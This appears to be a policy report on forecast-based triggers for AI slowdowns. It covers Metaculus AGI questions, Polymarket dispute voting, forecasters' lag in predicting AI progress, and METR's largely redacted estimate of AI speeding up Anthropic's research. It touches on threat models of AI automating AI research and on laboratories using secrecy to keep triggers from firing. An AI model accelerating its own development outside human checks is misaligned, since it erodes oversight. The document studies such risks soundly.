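- match human scores on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big";
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
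- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

It must also be one unified system, able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it is doing in the game. This stops someone from joining four specialised programs together and calling the result general.

These criteria were a reasonable guess in 2020 at what generality would require. Blockchain.News' *GPT45 AI News List* (2026) reports that by February 2026 commentators were crediting GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single model to meet all the criteria. Newer models are far stronger than these three, so the main obstacle may now be testing rather than ability. Someone has to run the tests under the stated conditions, and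 no company has much to gain from training its best model to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The exam criterion has held up least well over time. Laboratories train models on huge collections of internet text and rarely publish the contents, so outsiders cannot confirm that the training data included fewer than ten SAT exams. A model that answered every question correctly could fail the criterion over this limit, or pass because nobody checked it.

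*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with judges trying to catch the system out. A judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognise a commercial chatbot by its polite refusal. Passing may therefore depend on whether a company is willing to build a version of its product that pretends to be human.

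Traders disagree about which criterion is the obstacle. One trader bet "No" on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased, would decide the outcome.

### What the moving median means

Around the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus moved earlier, from 30 May 2027 (with 1,531 forecasters) to 11 December 2026 (with 1,554). It then shifted to later dates before moving earlier again.

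| Reading | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2024–25 | 14 October 2026 | September 2025 to May 2029 |
| By mid-July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| By late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

Between the readings of July 2025 and June 2026, the median moved back by almost 14 months. The passing of time could explain the whole change, even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the milestone would come before 28 December 2025. That date passed without a qualifying announcement. A forecaster who learned nothing else would discard that 25% and take the midpoint of the remaining 75%, which is where the old curve reached 62.5% (25% + 37.5%). If the old curve was evenly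 spread between its median in May 2027 and its upper quartile in May 2030, that point falls in November 2028. The median forecast made in June 2026 was some months earlier than that.

So the date is later mainly because the question had stayed open, which was partly due to its wording. The later date is not evidence that people expected slower progress.

Beliefs about AI also changed. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared the timelines of well-known forecasters and found that several moved later during 2025, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. In June 2026, the Metaculus median was still more than a year later than it had been the previous summer, which again suggests that something besides opinion about AI was affecting it.

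The latest reading is easier to attribute to AI. By late October 2026, the Metaculus median was almost ten months earlier than in June, although the passage of time should have pushed it later. The date for Metaculus's harder question, on a fully general system, moved from February 2033 to November 2030. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog still saw the February 2033 date on 4 September, so that change took at most a few weeks. The two questions set mostly different tasks, so a quirk in one would not explain a sudden shift in both.

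If laboratories had agreed to slow down once the median forecast date for weakly general AI was less than a year away, the trigger would have fired in autumn 2026. The median date was about two years away in June and about ten months away by late October. The forecasters may have been right that AI was advancing faster, but a chief executive would have had to tell investors that the company was slowing down because of a forecast about an Atari game, and a rival that wanted an excuse not to slow down could easily have found one.

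The parties could open a new question every year, with tests suited to current models, and agree on the date when the trigger switches to it. This would be better than rewriting the old question, which would break the series of forecasts and invite complaints from people who had already made theirs.

### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Even a well-drafted question needs someone to apply it. On its international site, Polymarket relies on UMA, an outside system whose voters hold a cryptocurrency of the same name. It is called an optimistic oracle because, as Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* explains, it assumes that a proposed outcome is correct unless someone puts up money to challenge it. A disputed market goes through these steps:

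1. **Proposal.** Someone proposes "Yes" or "No" and posts a bond. If nobody objects in time, the market pays out on that basis.
2. **Challenge.** Anyone who disagrees can post a matching bond. The first challenge leads to a new proposal, which others can challenge in turn.
3. **Token vote.** After a second challenge, UMA holders vote over 48 to 96 hours, with one vote for every token. They argue about the answer on the chat platform Discord, and trading on Polymarket continues throughout.
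4. **Payment.** The majority's answer decides who gets paid. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of the tokens they staked to voters on the winning side.

The penalty should discourage careless or dishonest votes, but it rewards agreement with the majority even when the majority is wrong. A voter who is sure that an event happened, but also sure that most others will vote "No", expects to lose money by voting "Yes". Voters therefore look for a focal point, as the laboratories do, and Polymarket's own statements are an obvious candidate.

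A dispute over a telephone call shows how this can affect a price. Donald Trump told reporters in March 2026 that he had spoken to Xi Jinping about the war in Iran, and about $12 million of contracts depended on whether the two had talked that month. Chinese state media never confirmed a call. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports that the odds of a conversation reached 96.5% on 29 March without any fresh news about one. A voter with roughly 10% of the votes had announced a "Yes" on Discord, and that message would have fired a trigger set at 90%. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as "No".

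### Two disputes over plain words

In 2025, Polymarket ran a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a matching black jacket and trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Photographs showed what he had worn, so the dispute was only about whether it counted as a suit. After about two weeks, token holders settled the market as "No", on the ground that credible reporting had not reached a consensus. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) puts the market's trading volume at $237 million.

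The second dispute was about whether a sale counted if it was announced after the deadline. A contract asked whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, Strategy told regulators that it had sold 32 bitcoins, worth about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. Two proposals to settle the contract as "No" were challenged, and the question went to a vote. Meanwhile, Polymarket added a note to the market's page that confirmation after the deadline did not count.

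About 98.6% of the voting power backed "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). One trader, who reported losing $500,000, complained that the note had left voters no choice. Galaxy (2026), a crypto company, argued that the original rules covered only whether Strategy sold bitcoin and set no deadline for announcing the sale. The wording supports that reading. The defence of "No" is that a market could never close without some cut-off for evidence, which is a good reason to state the cut-off at the start.

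An AI contract would be more likely to have this problem. Strategy had to report its sale to regulators within days, but a laboratory might reveal a research breakthrough months later or never. The draft question above therefore allows six months between the event and the report, though any fixed period will be too short for some cases.

More money in a market does not make such disagreements less likely. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent" peace. The words "transformative", "autonomous" and "general" would cause the same kind of dispute in an AI contract.

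### Who the voters are

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis that traced UMA votes through public blockchain records. It found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. The ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in most disputes. One prominent voter admitted regularly voting on contracts in which they held positions, and argued that people without a stake would not know enough to judge.

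Devor found conflicts more often. In a random sample of 50 disputed markets, 36 had voters with live bets, and those voters always voted the way they had bet. The samples cover different periods and the methods may differ, so the true rate is uncertain. A matching vote does not prove dishonesty, since someone who believes the answer is "Yes" would bet and vote that way. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the conflicted votes had not changed any result.

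Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had reached a vote in the previous 12 months. This is reassuring about a typical contract, which is easy to settle. The Journal's "nearly one in five" came to more than 300 disputes, which implies about 1,500 in a year. If those were 0.21% of all markets, there were around 700,000 markets, and most must have been routine questions about things like match results and crypto prices. A question on AI research has more in common with the Iran contract. A trigger's designers would need the dispute rate for questions of that kind, which nobody has published.

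The cost of buying control of a vote is also a concern. All UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million in May 2026. Buying a majority would push up the price, and the tokens' value would collapse if the buyer were caught, so an attack would cost more than $23 million if every token were voted. But many tokens are not voted, which makes a majority cheaper. Either sum would be small for a laboratory worth hundreds of billions of dollars. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. Polymarket was still using the process in December 2026, when *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (EconoTimes, 2026) described another market that had reached the final stage after two challenges.

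### Other ways to settle a question

Kalshi settles its own contracts under rules that it files with its US regulator. A spokesperson told Devor that it tries to prevent disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible outcome. Traders know who is responsible for a decision and where to complain, but settling in-house concentrates power in one company, which might have commercial ties to the firms its contracts are about. For example, Kalshi's prices appeared in ChatGPT during the 2026 World Cup, and Kalshi also ran a market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI. There is no evidence that either affected the other, but a rival of OpenAI could reasonably ask whether they were connected. Polymarket's newer US platform does not use UMA either.

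Another approach is to remove human judgment from settlement. The Defiant reports that on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid, the computers that run the network also settle its outcome markets, using software that reads a source chosen in advance. This works for a price or an election result, where the source publishes a clear answer. It would work for the draft question only if the evaluator's report ended with an explicit "Yes" or "No". The evaluator would then make the hard decision, and the software would only record it.

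Language models could read messier evidence. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster relied heavily on two AI models, Fable and Sol, to score ten predictions about AI. One was about whether an AI could play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. Whether that counts as playing "as well as" a ten-year-old depends on whether finishing matters more than speed, and a model has to choose an interpretation, just as a person would.

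Model adjudicators are cheap and quick, and they hold no tokens. But using Fable would create another conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes it and would probably be a party to any agreement among laboratories. A panel of models from several companies would reduce this problem. The parties would have to fix the model versions and instructions in advance, because a new version might give a different answer based on the same evidence.

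For a single high-stakes question, a small panel of named people is probably better than any of these. Metaculus uses a similar panel for its harder AI question. If nobody demonstrates a qualifying system and no developer credibly states that one exists, the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. A trigger's panel should not include a question author who has a forecast to defend. Its members should hold no positions, receive the same pay whatever they decide, and publish their reasons. The laboratories would have to approve the members before trading starts, while nobody knows whom a given ruling would favour.

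### How settlement errors change the price

Traders are paid according to the official outcome, so they have to forecast the adjudicator as well as the event. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *a* the chance that a true event is wrongly settled as "No", and *b* the chance that a false one is wrongly settled as "Yes". Ignoring interest and fees, a $1 contract has a fair price of

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

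Suppose the event has probability 0.60, *a* is 20% and *b* is 5%. The first term is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 and the second is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02, so the fair price is $0.50. The price would be $0.50 even if everyone in the market agreed that the event was 60% likely.

With these error rates, the fair price matches an event's probability only at 20%. It is too high below that level and too low above it. A contract on an event that is certain not to happen is worth 5 cents, because the adjudicator might wrongly settle it as "Yes", and a contract on an event that is certain to happen is worth only 80 cents. A trigger with a threshold of 85% would therefore never fire at a fair price, even if every trader knew that the event was coming.

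If the parties knew the error rates, they could correct for them by solving the formula for *p*:

*p* = (price − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

A price of 40 cents would then mean a probability of 0.35/0.75, or about 47%. But nobody knows the error rates for a question that an adjudicator will settle only once, and traders' guesses about them will change. If *p* stays at 0.60 and *b* at 5%, a rise in traders' estimate of *a* from 10% to 30% lowers the price from 56 cents to 44. A rumour about how the adjudicator reads one word could move the price that much, even without news about AI.

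Forecast aggregates have a similar bias, because platforms score forecasters on the official outcome. But some forecasters will ignore the small print and answer the question they think its author meant, so the aggregate mixes forecasts of the event with forecasts of the ruling.

### Why settlement matters before it happens

A forecast trigger can take effect before the question is settled. If the draft question reached its threshold in early 2027, the laboratories would slow down then, more than two years before the evaluator's final deadline. A dispute in 2029 may therefore seem too late to do any harm.

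The price in 2027 still depends on what traders expect to happen in 2029. Some traders plan to hold the contract until it pays out, and those who plan to sell next week need a buyer who cares about that payment or expects to resell to someone who does. Doubts about how the contract will be settled therefore move the price from the first day, and can decide whether the trigger fires.

A laboratory that controls the evaluator's access can influence the trigger without trading. If it announces that it will restrict access next year, a later "Yes" becomes harder to prove. If the contract treats missing evidence as "No", the price falls immediately, even though research inside the laboratory is going as fast as before. The agreement should treat a loss of access as a separate reason to respond, so that a laboratory cannot avoid a response by using secrecy to keep the price below the threshold.

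Changes to the rules can have the same effect. Polymarket added notes to the Trump–Xi and Strategy markets after people had placed their bets, and a note on an AI contract could push its price across the threshold in an afternoon. Some ambiguities will come to light only after trading begins, so forbidding clarifications from then on would be less practical than sending each one to the panel and suspending the trigger for a few days afterwards, while traders work out whether the news concerns AI or only the contract.

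A successful response also complicates settlement, because slowing down may prevent the event and make a justified warning look like a false alarm. The draft question begins with the condition "if no agreed slowdown has begun" to exclude such cases.

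## Checking how well forecasters have predicted AI

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, a trigger that relies on them will fire late, even if its question is well written. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since most of what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

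### Eighteen months of forecasts

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
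| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. Its 80% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

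Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters, so their errors on the first two rows were larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, only 23% of experts predicted that models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd had expected a score of 97% in 2030, and models came close to that more than three years early. The revenue forecast was late by about five months. A laboratory could perhaps tolerate a trigger that fires five months late, but one that fires three years late would be useless.

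The largest misses were in pure mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. This last miss is the most worrying for a trigger because the forecasters were looking only a few months ahead and had all the recent news.

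Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and some were informal remarks. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within the stated range and two were much too slow.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it reaches 64% after four more steps, but someone who expects another two points each time predicts 12%.

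### A tournament with its questions fixed in advance

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 avoids the problem of choosing forecasts after the outcomes are known. Its 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

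| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' misses, but a possible one for the experts'. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the four results were independent, all four would happen together about once in 32,000 tries. But the results were not independent, since a general improvement in language models would raise every score. The chance of all four is highest, at 2.3%, if the other three were certain to happen whenever the Olympiad result did. For the experts, the same two calculations give about one in 500 and 8.6%.

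The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so a trigger's designers can't solve the problem just by replacing superforecasters with experts.

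Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the trend rule. A trend line costs nothing to draw, so the parties ought to compare a forecast trigger with one before they pay for anything more elaborate.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* finds that forecasters in that earlier contest also underestimated progress on benchmarks, though not on other measures such as computing power. Earlier analyses of Metaculus's AI questions had found that the forecasts were better than chance but worse than the site's average across all subjects.

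### Why a steady lag is worse than random error

Averaging forecasts partly cancels out their random errors. If five forecasters each miss by about 10 points in independent directions, their average typically misses by 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. With 100 forecasters, the error falls to one point. But if all of them are 10 points too low, the average is also 10 points too low, however many there are.

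A lag also does the most harm when progress is fast. Suppose the published forecast is always six months behind the true probability, meaning the probability a fully informed forecaster would give. The true probability stays at 10% until month 0, then rises in a straight line to 100%, when the event happens. The trigger's threshold is 40%.

| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rise in the true probability | 1 point | 5 points |
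| True probability reaches 40% | Month 30 | Month 6 |
| Forecast reaches 40% and the trigger fires | Month 36 | Month 12 |
| True probability at that moment | 46% | 70% |
| Event happens | Month 90 | Month 18 |
| Warning with no lag | 60 months | 12 months |
| Warning with the lag | 54 months | 6 months |

In general, with a threshold of *θ* percent, a rise of *v* points a month and a lag of *L* months,

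warning time = (100 − *θ*)/*v* − *L*

The six-month lag takes away a tenth of the warning time when progress is slow and half of it when progress is fast. If the lag were 12 months, the trigger in the fast case would fire in the same month as the event.

Real lags are probably less regular than this and may be worse, because people who extend an old trend fall further behind as progress speeds up. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher reviewed software forecasts made on 14 January 2026 for that whole year. After one month, the forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

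### Whether to correct for the lag

Adding a fixed number of points to the published probability would not correct the trigger's timing in both cases. Adding six points makes the trigger fire on time in the slow case above, but in the fast case it fires only when the true probability is already 64%. Adding 30 points would fix the fast case, but in the slow case the trigger would fire immediately, seven and a half years before the event.

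The correction could instead depend on how quickly the forecast is rising. Extending the forecast's current slope by six months gives the true probability exactly, as long as the slope stays the same. But in the fast case, the forecast stays at 10% until month 6, when the true probability is already 40%. No formula based only on the forecast can detect an acceleration that forecasters haven't noticed yet.

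Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measured progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. Moving the scenario's dates earlier to correct for forecasters' usual underestimation of progress would have made them less accurate. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, so one source can need corrections in opposite directions for different questions.

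Forecasters may also correct themselves. Todd says that by the end of 2025 they had fixed both mistakes and later forecasts were more accurate. If so, applying a correction estimated from early 2025 to newer forecasts would correct for the same mistakes twice.

Revisions can indicate whether forecasters still lag behind the evidence. If they have already taken all available evidence into account, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long series of moves towards earlier dates suggests that they are still behind. In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys a year apart. That jump alone could be a reasonable response to news, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. But Sarma and colleagues find that estimates have moved earlier across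 surveys, markets and models based on computing power, which is harder to explain that way.

On this evidence, automatically correcting the forecast would be a mistake. Past errors mostly reflect one shared surprise, how quickly language models have improved since 2022, and it is hard to estimate a lag reliably from a single case. Publishing a trend line beside the forecast seems more useful. If capabilities exceed both, the forecast is probably out of date, and the parties could agree beforehand that this calls for an urgent review.

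### Whether markets do better

The track record of AI forecasts so far comes from surveys, panels and written scenarios. In theory, market prices shouldn't lag behind AI progress for long if enough traders are willing to wait for their money, because anyone who noticed the lag could buy "Yes" and profit. But many AI contracts are small or take years to settle.

Public forecasts have a good record overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

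Results for individual platforms depend heavily on the measure. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. It counted a market as right if its price favoured the outcome that occurred. By that measure, PredictIt was right in 93% of its markets, Kalshi in 78% and Polymarket in 67%.

This measure ignores how confident the prices were. If one platform had ten contracts at 95 cents and another had ten at 60 cents, all accurately priced, the first would favour the right outcome nine or ten times and the second about six times. Polymarket's 67% could therefore reflect poor prices or harder questions, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

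The economist Rajiv Sethi and co-authors object to this way of judging markets and test profitability instead. They take a rival forecast, such as a statistical model, and simulate a trader who believes it. If the model gives an event a 70% chance and the contract costs 60 cents, the trader buys. If the trader makes money across many contracts, the model contained information that the price didn't reflect. The test compares both forecasts on the same questions, so neither gains an advantage from an easy set of contracts.

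*Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi et al., 2021) compared PredictIt's prices in battleground states with The Economist's model of the 2020 election. The market was more accurate several months before the vote, and the model was more accurate close to it. One weakness of this test is that a single national swing can decide most of the contracts at once and make a lucky model look skilful.

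For AI, the natural benchmark for market prices would be a trend line. If a simulated trader who always bet on the trend continuing had made steady profits, that would suggest that prices lagged behind AI progress, as the panels' forecasts did. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would be easy to run and more useful for evaluating a market trigger than another study of elections.

### AI forecasters against people

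AI systems can now forecast thousands of questions at once and update their answers every hour, so a trigger might use them in place of a crowd. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people on ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about future events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. It projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters in November 2026. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one to two.

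AI systems likely matched superforecasters a few months earlier than the trend implied. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put a system from Cassi AI at the top, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. None differed significantly from the superforecasters. Cassi's *p*-value was 0.41, meaning that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time by chance.

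There are two serious objections to this result. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

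The other objection concerns the half of the test that uses questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August and found that 442 had done worse than the price they were shown. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten it. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. An AI system can score well here by staying near the price, so a good score is weak evidence of how it would do on a question that nobody trades.

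Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

If the bots gave 50% to the outcome and the professionals 60%, the bots score about −18. A positive score means the bots did better.

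| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest score, which is equivalent to forecasting 59.8% where the professionals forecast 60%. The difference is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so an aggregate of AI forecasts needs a way to leave out the weak ones.

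Results from public competitions are similar. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds such bots, but the leaderboard was public.

None of this removes the lag in forecasts about AI itself. AI systems were among the forecasters who gave 5% to a Millennium Prize problem. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. A trigger's question is likely to be conditional, like the draft question on training costs. Today's models are probably better at this, but Alexander says experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

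### From ordinary questions to an unprecedented one

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Typical questions in the Metaculus contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. Good calibration on these questions shows that a forecaster can find relevant information, use past frequencies and avoid overconfidence, all of which also help in forecasting AI.

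But a good overall record can hide a bad one on a single subject. Suppose a platform gave a 20% chance to each of 100,000 events, including 1,000 about AI. If half of the AI events happened and the other forecasts were perfectly calibrated, 20.3% of all the events would have happened. The platform would look excellent overall, even though its AI forecasts would have badly misled anyone who used them.

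Past frequencies are also of little use for forecasting an event without precedent. A forecaster can check how often Tesla's deliveries have changed by more than 10%, but AI has never taken over AI research before. Nor did the 2022 tournament's results show whom to trust on such questions, because accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

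The forecasts closest to a trigger's question haven't been tested. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The median estimates were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, assuming that AI systems had already beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The two groups nearly agree, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because both have underestimated the speed of AI progress before.

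The parties could build a more relevant record by asking shorter-term questions of the same kind, such as how much training costs will fall over the next three months. If forecasters give each of forty independent questions a 20% chance of "Yes", about eight should resolve "Yes", give or take two or three. Sixteen would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low. However, the outcomes of questions about AI tend to be correlated, so the parties would need more than forty questions spread over several years, and they may not have that much time.

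Part of the lag may come from missing information. Outsiders have to forecast from released models, while company leaders have usually seen the next ones. Those leaders also have products to sell, but by Todd's count their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'.

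## Getting what laboratories know into the forecast

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their findings are a rare measure of how much outside forecasters had been missing.

### What METR found and what the public saw

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

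The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, it had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. A trigger for self-accelerating research depends on whether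 AI is causing most of the speed-up, and outsiders have to take METR's conclusion on trust.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear once Anthropic's internal models are included. Even Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Secrecy only partly explains the surprise, because about six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

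The company's public wording also differed from its private wording. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2 and that it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A forecaster who had only the public sentence in August would have had little reason to expect this so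 soon.

Outsiders can try to estimate the missing figures. Cotra assumes that a model's capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If each contributed half of earlier progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

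The match is encouraging, but each step rests on an assumption, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Access to the redacted evidence would not remove all the doubt. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

Even a national parliament has so far failed to get METR's full report on AI research and development at Anthropic. On 4 December, Anthropic refused a request from the House of Commons business committee, while accepting that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). A rival laboratory has a much weaker claim to see the evidence than a parliament.

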